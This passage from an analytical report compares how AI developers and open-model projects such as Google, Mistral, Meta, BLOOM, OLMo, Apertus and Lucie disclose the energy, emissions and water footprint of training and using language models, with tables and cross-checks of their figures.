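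The study leaves training "to future work". It excludes external networks because Google does not control them, but that reason can't apply to models Google trains on its own clusters. Google's researchers had used hourly data from TPU data centres to calculate emissions for Gemma more than a year earlier, so a lack of meters is not a convincing explanation for omitting training either.

Leaving out training also makes the improvement Google reports harder to interpret. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. They list distillation among the likely causes: Google uses its larger models to train smaller ones that need less energy to run. The per-prompt figure reflects this saving but leaves out the energy used to train the larger models. The saving may well be far larger than that energy, but the study gives no figures for training energy,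 so readers can't check.

### Mistral: training and use in one total

The French company Mistral AI published the broadest study of a single commercial model, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). The study reports 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water for the company's Large 2 model. With support from ADEME, the French ecological transition agency, the consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the life-cycle assessment, a method that counts impacts from the making of the equipment onwards. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it.

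Mistral's study uses location-based emissions. It includes ordinary processors, cooling and hardware manufacturing, all of which Meta left out of its Llama 2 figure. Mistral calls the result a first approximation because the field has no standard for such accounts and no public impact factors (the footprint assigned to each unit of equipment or activity). For example, Mistral had to estimate the impact of making the GPUs. According to Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025), electricity for training and use was the main source of emissions, and hardware contributed a significant share that the consultants could not measure precisely.

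Mistral presents the 20,400 tonnes as the footprint of training Large 2, but in the same sentence it dates the figure "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage". The total therefore combines emissions from before the release with emissions that grow with every answer. If Mistral had calculated the total a year later, the same model would have had a larger "training" footprint. The 18 months are also puzzling, since Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before January 2025. The period may include time before the release or the use of earlier models.

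The total is not split between training and use, so training could have emitted 5,000 tonnes and use 15,000, or the other way round. A buyer who wants to know how much another million queries would add needs the figure for use, while a researcher who wants to know the emissions from building such a model needs the figure for training. TechSpot reports that training and use together produced 85.5% of the emissions, with the rest coming from equipment manufacturing and other sources.

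Mistral later attributed 95% of Large 2's life-cycle emissions to training, according to a paywalled article cited in Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025), a comparison by Sasha Luccioni and Theo Alves da Costa. Taken at face value, that is about 19,400 tonnes for training and 1,000 for use, but training and use together produced only 85.5% of the total. Either Mistral assigned part of the hardware emissions to training, or the 95% is a share of the 85.5%, in which case training emitted about 16,600 tonnes.

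A rough check supports the split. Mistral estimates that one 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 grams. At that rate, 1,000 tonnes would cover nearly 900 million answers, or about 1.6 million a day over 18 months. Hugging Face cites an outside estimate of more than 4.2 million active users for Le Chat. The number of daily answers and the number of users are of a similar order, given that many users don't ask a question every day and that Large 2 was only one of Mistral's models.

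Even the lower training estimate is nearly twice the 8,930 tonnes that Meta states for Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than three times as many parameters as Large 2. Mistral's wider boundary must explain part of this gap. Differences in the grid, or experiments that only one company counted, could explain more. Mistral gives no energy figure or GPU-hours, so outsiders can't work out how much each cause contributes. Mistral also doesn't specify in its statement whether "training" includes failed runs and tests.

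Mistral could have avoided much of this by following its own recommendations. It proposes that companies publish the absolute impact of training a model and the impact of each additional use, perhaps as a legal duty. It also proposes that they track use's share of the total impact internally and choose whether to disclose it. Mistral's statement gives the impact of each additional use but combines the impact of training with that of use. Disclosing use's share would have let readers separate the two.

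### Salesforce: estimates by stage, for small tools

Salesforce, which sells business software, has added energy use and carbon emissions to some of its model cards. Its *Measuring AI's Environmental Impact* describes separate estimates for pretraining, post-training and use. Mistral's total isn't divided this way, and Meta's Llama 4 figure leaves out one of these stages.

The first model cards to include the estimates describe specialised models called First Name Match, Account Match and TextEval. Salesforce gives no energy or carbon values for them in the text of its announcement, and it limits the new section to "select" models. Small models like these are easier to account for than large ones. Still, the example weakens the claim that developers have no format for reporting training energy, because Salesforce built the calculation into its existing process for writing model cards.

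Salesforce bases the estimates on the type of hardware, how busy the GPUs were, the running time and the region of the data centre. Its method comes from AI Energy Score, a project it helped develop that measures the energy models use on set tasks. Elsworth and colleagues point out that the project's benchmark counts mainly the energy used by GPUs. The benchmark leaves out idle machines, and the project suggests adding 30% for ordinary processors and memory and applying a PUE of 1.2. Salesforce does not say in its announcement whether its cards include these additions, which together would raise an estimate by 56%.

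### OpenAI: one sentence about a query

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (about 0.32 millilitres) of water. He did not define an average query, name the model, explain what equipment the figures cover or give any emissions. Elsworth and colleagues object that nobody can compare the figures with other estimates without knowing the method. The post also has no information on training. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) relies on approximate public estimates instead of audited disclosures for the training footprint of closed models such as GPT-4.

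Hugging Face advises against ranking models by Altman's 0.34 watt-hours and Google's 0.24, although the figures look comparable. Luccioni and Alves da Costa graded the disclosures on how clear and sound their methods were, giving OpenAI a D, Google a B− and Mistral a B, but called the grades subjective. Google did not describe what a median prompt contains, and neither Google nor OpenAI stated the length of an answer. Mistral specified 400 tokens but gave no energy figure. The water figures differ even more. Mistral's 45 millilitres per answer is more than 170 times Google's 0.26, but Google counts only the water its data centres use.

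The comparison also criticises per-query figures published without totals, because total energy use can rise even as the energy per query falls, if the number of queries grows faster. Luccioni and Alves da Costa multiplied Altman's figure by an outside estimate of 2.5 billion prompts a day and got about 310,000 MWh a year. The Llama 3.1 training run used less than a tenth of that, 27,510 MWh, if calculated at the chips' rated power. A year of use could therefore easily consume more energy than a final training run for a service as popular as ChatGPT, so Elsworth and colleagues have a reasonable case for studying use. For Mistral's Large 2, however, training accounted for nearly all of the footprint. The balance between training and use depends on how many people use a model, so a per-query figure can't replace a training figure.

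Anthropic, xAI and Cohere appear to have published no energy or water data for individual models or queries, and Amazon none specific to AI. This is based on March 2026 entries in The waterlens' *AI Water Transparency Report* (2026), an online tracker without a named author. The tracker is a useful lead, but its entries need checking against the companies' own documents. For example, it lists Mistral as having published energy data, but Hugging Face faults Mistral's study for not including an energy figure. The entries also predate the models that these companies have released since the spring.

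### The disclosures side by side

A dash in the table means that the company's statement on the footprint doesn't include that information. The Llama, DINOv3 and Gemma figures cover only training, and the per-prompt figures cover only use.

| Developer and model | Figure given | Stages covered | Power | PUE | Basis for emissions | Water | Embodied emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, first Llama models (2023) | 2,638 MWh; 1,015 t | About five months of development | Assumed | 1.1 | US average | – | – |
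| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | 3.3 million GPU-hours; 539 t | Pretraining | Assumed, 350–400 W | Cooling left out | Not labelled; Meta claims full offsetting | – | Left out |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (2024) | 39.3 million GPU-hours; 11,390 t | "Training" | Assumed, 700 W | Mentioned, no value | Location-based; market-based is 0 | – | – |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | 7.38 million GPU-hours; 1,999 t | Pretraining, without Behemoth | Assumed, 700 W | Mentioned, no value | Location-based; market-based is 0 | – | – |
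| Meta, DINOv3 (2025) | 9 million GPU-hours; about 2,600 t | Whole project | Assumed | 1.1 | US average | – | – |
| Google, Gemma (2024) | About 131 t | Pretraining | Measured | Overhead included, no value | Not labelled | – | Unclear |
| Google, Gemma 2 (2024) | 1,247.61 t | Pretraining | Measured | Overhead included, no value | Not labelled | – | Unclear |
| Google, Gemini app (2025) | 0.24 Wh; 0.03 g per median prompt | Use only | Measured | About 1.1 | Market-based | 0.26 ml, on site | Included |
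| Mistral, Large 2 (2025) | 20,400 t | Training and 18 months of use | – | Cooling included, no value | Location-based | 281,000 m³ | Included |
| Salesforce, selected models | Energy and carbon, in the model cards | Pretraining, post-training and use, separately | Estimated from hardware and running time | – | Data-centre region | – | – |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT (2025) | 0.34 Wh per average query | Use only | – | – | No emissions given | 0.32 ml | – |

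## What have open-model projects published?

Some of the fullest accounts of a model's footprint come from open-model projects, which publish their data, code and training records as well as the model's weights. Universities, non-profits and public computing centres run most of these projects. Their accounts tend to cover more than companies' statements, including idle equipment, experiments and hardware manufacturing, but they still depend on assumptions. Readers can test those assumptions because the inputs are public, and doing so changes a few of the published totals.

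### BLOOM

BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. The model has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 natural languages. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) was the first detailed attempt to count more of a language model's footprint than the electricity used in training. The study first appeared in November 2022.

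The final training run lasted 118 days and took 1.08 million GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The team could not track the chips' power use over the whole run, but spot checks had shown that they were busy nearly all the time, so it assumed that each one drew its rated 400 watts, for a total of 433 MWh. This total leaves out the servers' CPUs, which the team thought used about a fortieth as much energy. At the team's value for the French grid, 57 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the run emitted 24.7 tonnes.

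The team did measure the power drawn by the equipment around the chips. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling for this part of Jean Zay drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on without any work added 64 kilowatts, and training BLOOM added another 109, for a total of 200. The team called the 91 kilowatts that did not come from training "idle" power and multiplied it by the length of the run, which gave 257 MWh, or 14.6 tonnes of emissions.

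Manufacturing the hardware added 11.2 tonnes. Nvidia had published no footprint for its GPUs, so the team used an outside estimate for the GPUs and the manufacturer's figure for a similar server.

| What the total includes | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the chips | 24.7 t | 24.7 t |
| Idle servers, network, storage and cooling | 14.6 t | 39.3 t |
| Manufacture of servers and chips | 11.2 t | 50.5 t |

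The two electricity figures probably overlap, because a chip's rated power includes what it would draw while idle, and the idle measurement already counts that. The team's own readings showed a draw of 200 kilowatts, which would come to 564 MWh over the whole run, while the two published figures add up to 690 MWh. If those readings were typical of the run, electricity caused about 32 tonnes of emissions instead of 39, and the full total was about 43 tonnes.

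BigScience's two papers on this training run disagree about idle power. *BLOOM* (2022), which introduced the model, has almost the same figures for chips and manufacture as the other paper, but it puts idle equipment at 45 tonnes, a difference of 30, for a total of 81. Most developers leave idle equipment out altogether.

BLOOM's low emissions owe more to the clean French grid than to any energy savings. Luccioni and colleagues compare BLOOM with OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size. BLOOM used more electricity for its chips (433 MWh against 324) but emitted about a third as much (25 tonnes against 70), because OPT's electricity had four times the carbon intensity. An outsider who assumes the wrong location can therefore be far off. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) describes a method that estimated 220 tonnes for BLOOM, and attributes the error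 to wrong assumptions about where the training took place and how the electricity was generated.

The study also covers the experiments before the final run. All of BigScience's computing on Jean Zay took 3.46 million GPU-hours, and electricity for the chips caused 66.3 tonnes of emissions. The final run accounts for 37% of those emissions. The next largest source was training a 104-billion-parameter model, at 15.2 tonnes, and testing the models added 2.5 tonnes. Not all of the computing outside the final run was strictly for development, since BigScience also released some of the smaller models.

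Luccioni and colleagues put the whole project's emissions at 123.8 tonnes, including idle power and manufacture, by adding 73.3 tonnes to the final run's 50.5 tonnes. But the 73.3 tonnes appear to cover idle power and manufacture for the entire project, so they would need to be added to the project's 66.3 tonnes from chip electricity instead. That gives about 140 tonnes, more than five times the emissions from chip electricity in the final run.

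Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues made a similar argument in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2022). They objected that most papers counted only the computing used strictly for training, and set out to assess a large Arabic model more broadly.

### The OLMo models up to 13 billion parameters

Three years after BLOOM, the Allen Institute and its partners published a similar account of the OLMo models that preceded Olmo 3. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the whole series emitted 493 tonnes and consumed 2,769 cubic metres of water.

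| | Energy | Emissions | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 913 MWh | 312 t | 1,921 m³ |
| Development | 459 MWh | 159 t | 843 m³ |
| Hardware manufacture | – | 22 t | 5 m³ |
| Total | 1,372 MWh | 493 t | 2,769 m³ |

The team's main advance on BLOOM was to measure the chips' power. For each run, it logged the power of the GPUs in one server several times a second and multiplied the result by the number of servers. While training a 7-billion-parameter model, the average chip drew over 600 watts, or more than 85% of its rated 700. Each time training paused to save a copy of the model, the draw fell to just over 100 watts. A calculation from rated power misses both the difference between actual and rated power during training and the drops during pauses.

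Much of the rest is based on assumptions. The team used one server to represent as many as 128. It measured only the GPUs, so it calls its results a lower bound. Applying the factor of 1.74 for servers and other computing equipment that Morrison and colleagues used a year later for Olmo 3 would have raised the 471 tonnes from electricity to about 820.

The data-centre operators supplied the PUE, which was between 1.1 and 1.2 at the Texas site (the team used 1.2) and 1.12 in Iowa. The Texas site does not cool by evaporation, so the team set its on-site water use to zero. Nearly all of the 2,769 cubic metres therefore evaporated at power plants, and the team calculated that amount from regional averages. Each kilowatt-hour consumed 1.29 litres of water in Texas and 3.10 in Iowa, so the 13-billion-parameter model, which the team trained in Iowa, accounts for almost half of the water in the final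 runs but only a quarter of the energy.

That model's figures also appear to contain an error. Its reported emissions of 101 tonnes and energy use of 230 MWh imply 0.44 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, well above the 0.351 that the team says it used. Multiplying by the PUE twice would explain the difference. Without the second multiplication, emissions would be about 81 tonnes if the 230 MWh already include cooling, or 90 tonnes if they don't.

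A larger question is how to count the footprint of one of the original 7-billion-parameter models, which the Allen Institute trained on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. The run used 149 MWh, 16% of the energy in the final runs, but the team counted its emissions and water use as zero because LUMI runs on hydropower. Other LUMI users do count emissions from its electricity. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) uses 0.004 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt-hour, a median for hydropower plants without large reservoirs. *Follow the Path* (2025), a study of how to make language models more factual, notes that LUMI ran on green energy but applies the Finnish average of 0.085 kilograms.

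The OLMo run on LUMI emitted an estimated 0, 0.6 or 12.7 tonnes, depending on which of these carbon intensities is used. Using the same 149 MWh in Texas would have emitted about 49 tonnes. Choosing among these values resembles choosing between market-based and location-based accounting, but none of the three groups uses those terms.

### How much of the work was development?

The OLMo team used 680,000 GPU-hours on 813 development runs. These runs consumed about half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the combined total.

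In their later paper on Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues overstate development's share in the earlier result. They describe development as "approximately equal" to the final models, and as about half of all compute, but the 2025 figures are 159 tonnes for development and 312 tonnes for the final models. The mistake makes the rise in development's share between the two generations look smaller than it was.

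The development share also depends on what counts as a final run. Six of the 13 models that the OLMo team listed under final runs were never released and were trained for internal experiments. Counting their 84 MWh as development, as the usual definition would, raises the development share of the energy from 33% to 40%. BigScience did the reverse, and its experiments category includes some models that it later released. BLOOM's 63% and OLMo's 33% therefore differ partly because the two teams categorized similar models differently.

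The BLOOM study published a breakdown of the footprint of BigScience's experiments, based on rated power. Morrison and colleagues' 2025 study based its breakdown on measured power and also included water. Morrison and colleagues believed they were the first to report the footprint of developing a large language model, although the BLOOM study came earlier.

### Apertus, Lucie and smaller projects

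Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released the Apertus models in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus* (2025), pretraining the larger model used an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours (5,000 MWh). That is much more than BLOOM or OLMo used, and close to the 5,166 MWh that Meta's model card implies for the two Llama 4 models.

The Apertus team calculated the 5 gigawatt-hours from a projected run rather than the actual one. It estimated that, with everything working properly, it could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, and assumed each drew 560 watts. That comes to nearly 9 million GPU-hours. The team counted around 6 million for the main run, excluding failures, downtime and early performance problems. At 560 watts, 6 million GPU-hours would use only 3.4 gigawatt-hours. The higher figure may well be closer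 to the actual energy use, but nobody outside the project can tell how much the failures and downtime added.

The report doesn't give carbon emissions in tonnes. It describes CSCS as almost carbon neutral because the centre relies on hydropower, and adds that the cooling system returns all its water to Lake Lugano. Readers can still estimate the emissions from the reported energy use by applying a carbon intensity of their own. Five gigawatt-hours would emit 20 tonnes at the Finnish team's value for hydropower, and more than 1,900 tonnes at the American average that Meta once used.

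For the next release, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the logged parts of the main pretraining runs used about 2 million GPU-hours, or 1.1 gigawatt-hours. This total leaves out post-training, evaluation, experiments and idle time. The paper also reports the computing time allocated to the whole project, which was 9 million GPU-hours, or 5 gigawatt-hours.

The gap includes the post-training of the released models and may also include allocated time that the project didn't use, so it doesn't measure development compute alone. Some of the post-training was small. Aligning the 70-billion-parameter model with human preferences through online preference optimisation took less than 12 hours on 576 chips, or under 7,000 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning took more, but the report has no GPU-hour total for them.

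A model's reported footprint can also look smaller when the model builds on an earlier one. The Apertus team made Apertus 1.5 by continuing to train Apertus 1.0, so a full account of the energy needed to create it would include at least part of the 5 gigawatt-hours used for Apertus 1.0.

Lucie 7B, a French model, can be compared with BLOOM because both were trained on the Jean Zay supercomputer, though Lucie used newer chips. In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) estimate 21.1 tonnes for 575,000 GPU-hours. One of the three works at the centre that runs Jean Zay, which helps explain how good their data are. They took nine months of electricity readings for all the H100 chips and their storage, added a share of the cooling and power equipment, and assigned Lucie about 5% of the total based on its GPU-hours.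 The electricity was measured, but the estimate reflects average use of those chips rather than Lucie's own run.

Hardware manufacturing makes up 46% of the total, compared with 22% for BLOOM. Much of the difference comes from the carbon intensity of the electricity. Léobet and colleagues use 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour for France in 2024, well under half the value in the BLOOM study, which lowers the total and raises manufacturing's share of it. They also count storage, cooling and power equipment, which the BLOOM team left out for lack of data.

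Their water figure is weaker. They assign Lucie 5% of the water that evaporates at the computing centre, or 76 cubic metres. But the 5% is Lucie's share of the H100 chips, and those chips use only about half of the centre's electricity. Allocating the water by electricity use gives about 36 cubic metres. They also leave out the water consumed at power plants, which they plan to include in a later version. At the 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour they quote for French electricity, that would add roughly 450 cubic metres.

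Smaller projects sometimes report a figure too. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) reports emissions of 1.3 tonnes for four fine-tuning runs and gives a separate estimate for preference optimisation.

Disclosure varies even within one country. *Made in Hungary* (2026), a comparison of Hungarian language models, found that the developers of one model, RACKA, had reported emissions of 1,290 kilograms, and the paper's own reconstruction came within 3.5% of that figure. The publication on a model from OTP, a bank, describes four months of training on 96 chips but gives no energy use. The developers of a third model, ChatPULI, did not even state how long training took.

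| Project | Figure | Work covered | Chip power | Other equipment | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Water | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 690 MWh; 50.5 t | Final run; experiments listed separately | Assumed, 400 W | Measured | 57 | – | Included |
| OLMo, up to 13B (2025) | 1,372 MWh; 493 t | Final runs and development | Measured on one server per run | Cooling and power losses only | 332 in Texas, 351 in Iowa, 0 on LUMI | 2,769 m³, nearly all at power plants | Included |
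| Apertus 1.0 (2025) | 5,000 MWh | Pretraining of the 70B model | Assumed, 560 W | – | None given; hydropower | None consumed by cooling | – |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 1,100 MWh logged; 5,000 MWh for the project | Continued pretraining; whole allocation | Assumed, 560 W | – | None given; hydropower | No figure; closed-cycle cooling | – |
| Lucie 7B (2026) | 21.1 t | Data preparation and pretraining | Metered across all users | Included | 21.7 | 76 m³ on site | Included |

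### Does openness lead to disclosure?

Most open models disclose less than these projects do. Fershad Irani of the Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet, helped build a directory of Hugging Face models whose cards use the site's standard emissions field. In *AI model cards in carbon.txt and an AI Sustainability Directory*, Irani counts about 2,500 such models among 2.7 million, or 0.09%. About 650 of the 2,500 entries are in the wrong format, and many list only an emissions figure.

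The count misses developers who state their emissions in a paper or in the text of the card, and many of the 2.7 million must be small modifications that took little energy. Even so, it shows that developers who upload a model's weights don't routinely report the emissions from training it. To do so, they have to record electricity use during training and then decide to publish it.

The projects that do publish can do so more easily than a large company. They have usually already released their computing time, model size and training data, so an energy figure gives competitors no new information. Their researchers can also publish the footprint as a scientific result, as the BLOOM, OLMo and Lucie teams did. A public computing centre also has less reason than a commercial one to keep its energy readings private.

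Developers do not need a public supercomputer to report their footprint. The OLMo team rented most of its computing from commercial operators and still got the power usage effectiveness (PUE) by asking for it. This weakens the argument that developers who rent computing cannot report because the operator has the data.

Scale explains part of the difference between open projects and companies. At the chips' rated power, training the Llama 3.1 models took about 60 times as much electricity as BLOOM's final run, and a company may worry more about how people will interpret such a large figure. But training Apertus took about as much electricity as training Llama 4, on similar assumptions, and the Apertus team published both an energy figure and the allocation for the whole project.

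Open projects report more of their work, but their measurements are not always better. The BLOOM and Apertus teams assumed a value for their chips' power draw, as Meta did. For Gemma, Google used hourly readings from its data centres, which are better evidence than an assumed value, but published only the total emissions in tonnes. Mistral counted emissions from manufacturing hardware, which the Apertus team did not.

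*Position* points out that a company may have to publish a corporate sustainability report, while a loose community of developers does not. This has made little difference so far to what developers disclose about training individual models, because the corporate rules do not require a training footprint for each model.

### Applying the ratios to frontier models

The companies that train frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, publish so little that readers might use a ratio from an open project to estimate those models' footprint. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on which ratio is used.

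Ratios that come from the hardware are the safest to reuse for other models. Meta trained Llama 4 on the same type of chip as most of the OLMo models and assumed each chip drew its full 700 watts. If Meta's chips also averaged about 600 watts, its energy figure is some 17% too high, before counting cooling and other equipment. Meta's software and much larger clusters could change the average power draw, but probably not by a factor of two.

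Ratios between emissions figures are less reliable because they depend on the grid's carbon intensity. In the BLOOM study, manufacturing the hardware accounts for 22% of total emissions. On the grid the study lists for GPT-3, at 429 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same run on the same hardware would have emitted about 307 tonnes in total, with manufacturing making up less than 4%. Applying the 22% to a model trained on an average American grid would overstate manufacturing's share several times over.

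The ratio of total computing to the computing used in the final runs varies most. It was 1.5 for OLMo, 2.7 for BLOOM and 5.6 for Olmo 3, which had far more post-training. Multiplying the 1,999 tonnes that Meta reports for Llama 4 by these ratios gives about 3,000 to 11,000 tonnes. Relative to its final runs, a company may run more experiments than a non-profit because it can afford to, or fewer because its final runs are so large.

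The little evidence from companies points towards the upper end. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs make up only 10–23% of spending on research and development computing at three major AI companies. Total spending is therefore between 4 and 10 times spending on final runs. This ratio supports the view that the omitted work is large, but it can't be used to scale up a model's reported footprint, because it measures money instead of electricity and includes research that may have nothing to do with that model.

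## Which stages of making a model do the figures leave out?

Most published footprints cover the final training run, and some cover only its pretraining. In May 2026, Morrison and colleagues published the fullest account so far of what these figures omit, for the Olmo 3 family. The final runs produced about 15% of the project's estimated emissions. The rest came from running experiments, generating synthetic data and manufacturing the hardware.

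### The Olmo 3 accounts

The study covers four models, a Think version and an Instruct version of Olmo 3 at each of two sizes. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. At each size, the two versions share pretraining, mid-training, long-document training and a round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning, then go through separate post-training.

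Morrison and colleagues logged the GPUs' power during training, as the OLMo team had in 2025. They roughly doubled the result to cover servers, networks and cooling, and calculated emissions using the carbon intensity given by the power supplier in Texas. They counted the runs that led to the released models separately from the searches for good settings, failed runs, tests of data mixtures and ablations (experiments that change one ingredient to see its effect). The table's electricity figures for development and synthetic data are calculated from the stated emissions and carbon intensity.

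| | GPU-hours | Electricity | Emissions | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 1,947 MWh | 647 t | 15% |
| Development | 6.85 million | about 8,300 MWh | 2,757 t | 65% |
| Synthetic data | 4.87 million, on different chips | about 2,030 MWh | 675 t | 16% |
| Hardware manufacture | – | – | 172 t | 4% |
| Total | 13.2 million | about 12,300 MWh | 4,251 t | 100% |

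The Olmo total of 12.3 gigawatt-hours covers whole buildings during every stage. The 5.2 gigawatt-hours that Meta's model card implies for Llama 4 is less than half that, but it covers only the chips during pretraining.

In the study, development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours on the Texas cluster, not counting synthetic data. Development and the final runs together therefore took 5.6 times the GPU-hours of the final runs alone. They used 5.3 times the electricity, which Morrison and colleagues round to "roughly 5×". The electricity ratio is lower because each chip drew about 580 watts in development and about 630 in the final runs.

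The other ratio compares all emissions, including those from synthetic data and hardware manufacture, with those of the final runs, and comes to 6.6 (4,251 tonnes divided by 647). If Olmo 3's developer had reported only pretraining, as Meta did for Llama 4, it would have stated 573 tonnes. The full total is 7.4 times that.

### Where the experiments went

Development took most of the computing at every stage, though the share varied.

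| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training, long documents and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% |
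| Reinforcement learning, generating text | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% |

Pretraining has the lowest share because its final runs are so large. A final run of preference optimisation is short, but the team tried many candidates before settling on one. The final runs of mid-training are also fairly small, and the team tested a great many data recipes for them.

Pretraining, mid-training and data mixing account for 76% of all development hours. Post-training accounts for the other 24%, although development took more than 91% of the hours in every post-training stage. A developer that added its released models' post-training to a pretraining figure would still miss most of the omitted work.

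Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth in development to the number of stages, arguing that a pipeline with only pretraining has one major cycle of experiments while theirs has at least six. The extra stages must explain part of the rise from development's one-third share of energy in the 2025 OLMo accounts. But development was already 68.5% of pretraining on its own, so the team also experimented much more within that stage. Its 2.79 million development hours would be enough for about twelve complete pretraining runs of the 7-billion-parameter model. The study doesn't divide these hours by purpose, so readers can't tell how many went to failed runs and how many to planned comparisons.

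Separating final runs from development also took some judgement. The team merged two of the large model's four fine-tuning runs, so the accounts list those two as final. The released family also includes the RL-Zero models, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They aren't listed among the final runs, so the study presumably counts their hours as development, if it counts them at all.

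The table has no separate row for evaluation. Ettinger and colleagues report that testing checkpoints (saved copies of a model) took a larger share of the computing in post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers to test questions. After fine-tuning the large model, the team spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and checks before it could start the next stage.

### Why reasoning made post-training so expensive

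After the stages they share, the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 98,464 kilowatt-hours, about 17 times the 5,659 used by its Instruct counterpart. Nearly all of the difference comes from reinforcement learning.

The team split this work between two groups of GPUs. One group, the generator, writes the attempts one token at a time. The other, the trainer, uses the attempts' scores to update the model and can process a finished attempt all at once. The reasoning models' attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768, and a few very long ones could hold up a whole round. Generating the attempts took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, and the trainer's GPUs sat idle for roughly three-quarters of the time.

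The Think model produced longer answers and trained for more rounds than the Instruct model, so its trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 564 million for Instruct. The generator used 87% of the energy in the Think model's own post-training.

The gap between the Think and Instruct models is 13.5-fold in GPU-hours and wider still in energy. The Think model used two and a half generator hours for every trainer hour, while the Instruct model used equal numbers of each, and generator chips draw about three times as much power as trainer chips, or more. The team had already made the process more efficient, for instance by starting a new attempt as soon as another finished, which avoided an estimated 54% waste. Without such measures, training could have used much more energy.

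The generator's power is less certain than the trainer's. Dividing its stated energy by its GPU-hours and the overhead gives 600 watts per GPU for all four models, while the trainer's average varies from 129 to 218 watts. The team seems to have used one estimate for every generator instead of measuring each run. An error in that estimate would change the kilowatt-hours but barely change the ratio between the Think and Instruct models. At 400 watts, Think would still use about 16 times as much energy as Instruct.

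What the comparison includes matters much more:

- For the 7-billion-parameter models, the ratio is only 1.8 (8,524 kilowatt-hours against 4,646).
- The 17 leaves out the fine-tuning on worked reasoning, because both versions use it. For the 32-billion-parameter model it took 24,864 kilowatt-hours. If each version's total includes that stage in full, the ratio falls to 4.
- Including pretraining and everything else in the final runs, the large Think model used about 6% more energy than the large Instruct model.

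The ratio also depends on when the team stopped reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues write that this stage took about 5 days for the first large Think model. The 21-day extension on 224 GPUs alone comes to about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the 95,900 that Morrison and colleagues list for all of this model's reinforcement learning. The two papers may treat downtime differently, or the accounts may not cover the whole extension. If the first 5 days also ran on 224 GPUs, the ratio on the day of the first release would have been about 5.

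Reinforcement learning still accounts for 17% of the GPU-hours on the Texas cluster, with 115,000 for its final runs and another 1.3 million for development. Morrison and colleagues expect this share to grow as developers train models to use tools and carry out long sequences of actions. They also report that reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning, compared with the preference-optimised models.

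### Synthetic data

Generating synthetic data emitted an estimated 675 tonnes, slightly more than all the final training runs. The team used the data for fine-tuning and preference optimisation. They also ran a model on candidate problems for reinforcement learning and discarded those the model solved too often to learn from.

The 675-tonne estimate is the weakest of the large figures in the accounts. The work ran on Frontier, a government supercomputer in Tennessee, but the estimate follows exactly from an assumed 200 watts for each half of an AMD chip and the overheads and carbon intensity of the Texas cluster. It therefore doesn't reflect Frontier's own cooling or grid. At 150 watts the result would be 506 tonnes, and at 250 watts it would be 843. The hardware estimate has a similar problem, since it gives each half-chip the same manufacturing emissions per hour as a whole Nvidia H100.

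Even so, the footprint of generating synthetic data would not be negligible under any plausible correction to the estimate. The estimate also excludes the training of the models that generated the data. Their developers may have already counted that training in their own footprints, but most publish no figures.

At least one developer states what its figures leave out. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives GPU-hours for each stage of making a model for Indian languages, about 53,000 in all, and says that these exclude tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations, experimental branches and the use of models for translation. This is more informative than a total with no stated exclusions, but readers still don't know how many GPU-hours the excluded work took.

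### Other projects

Two other projects have published enough to compare, and their ratios lie on either side of Olmo 3's.

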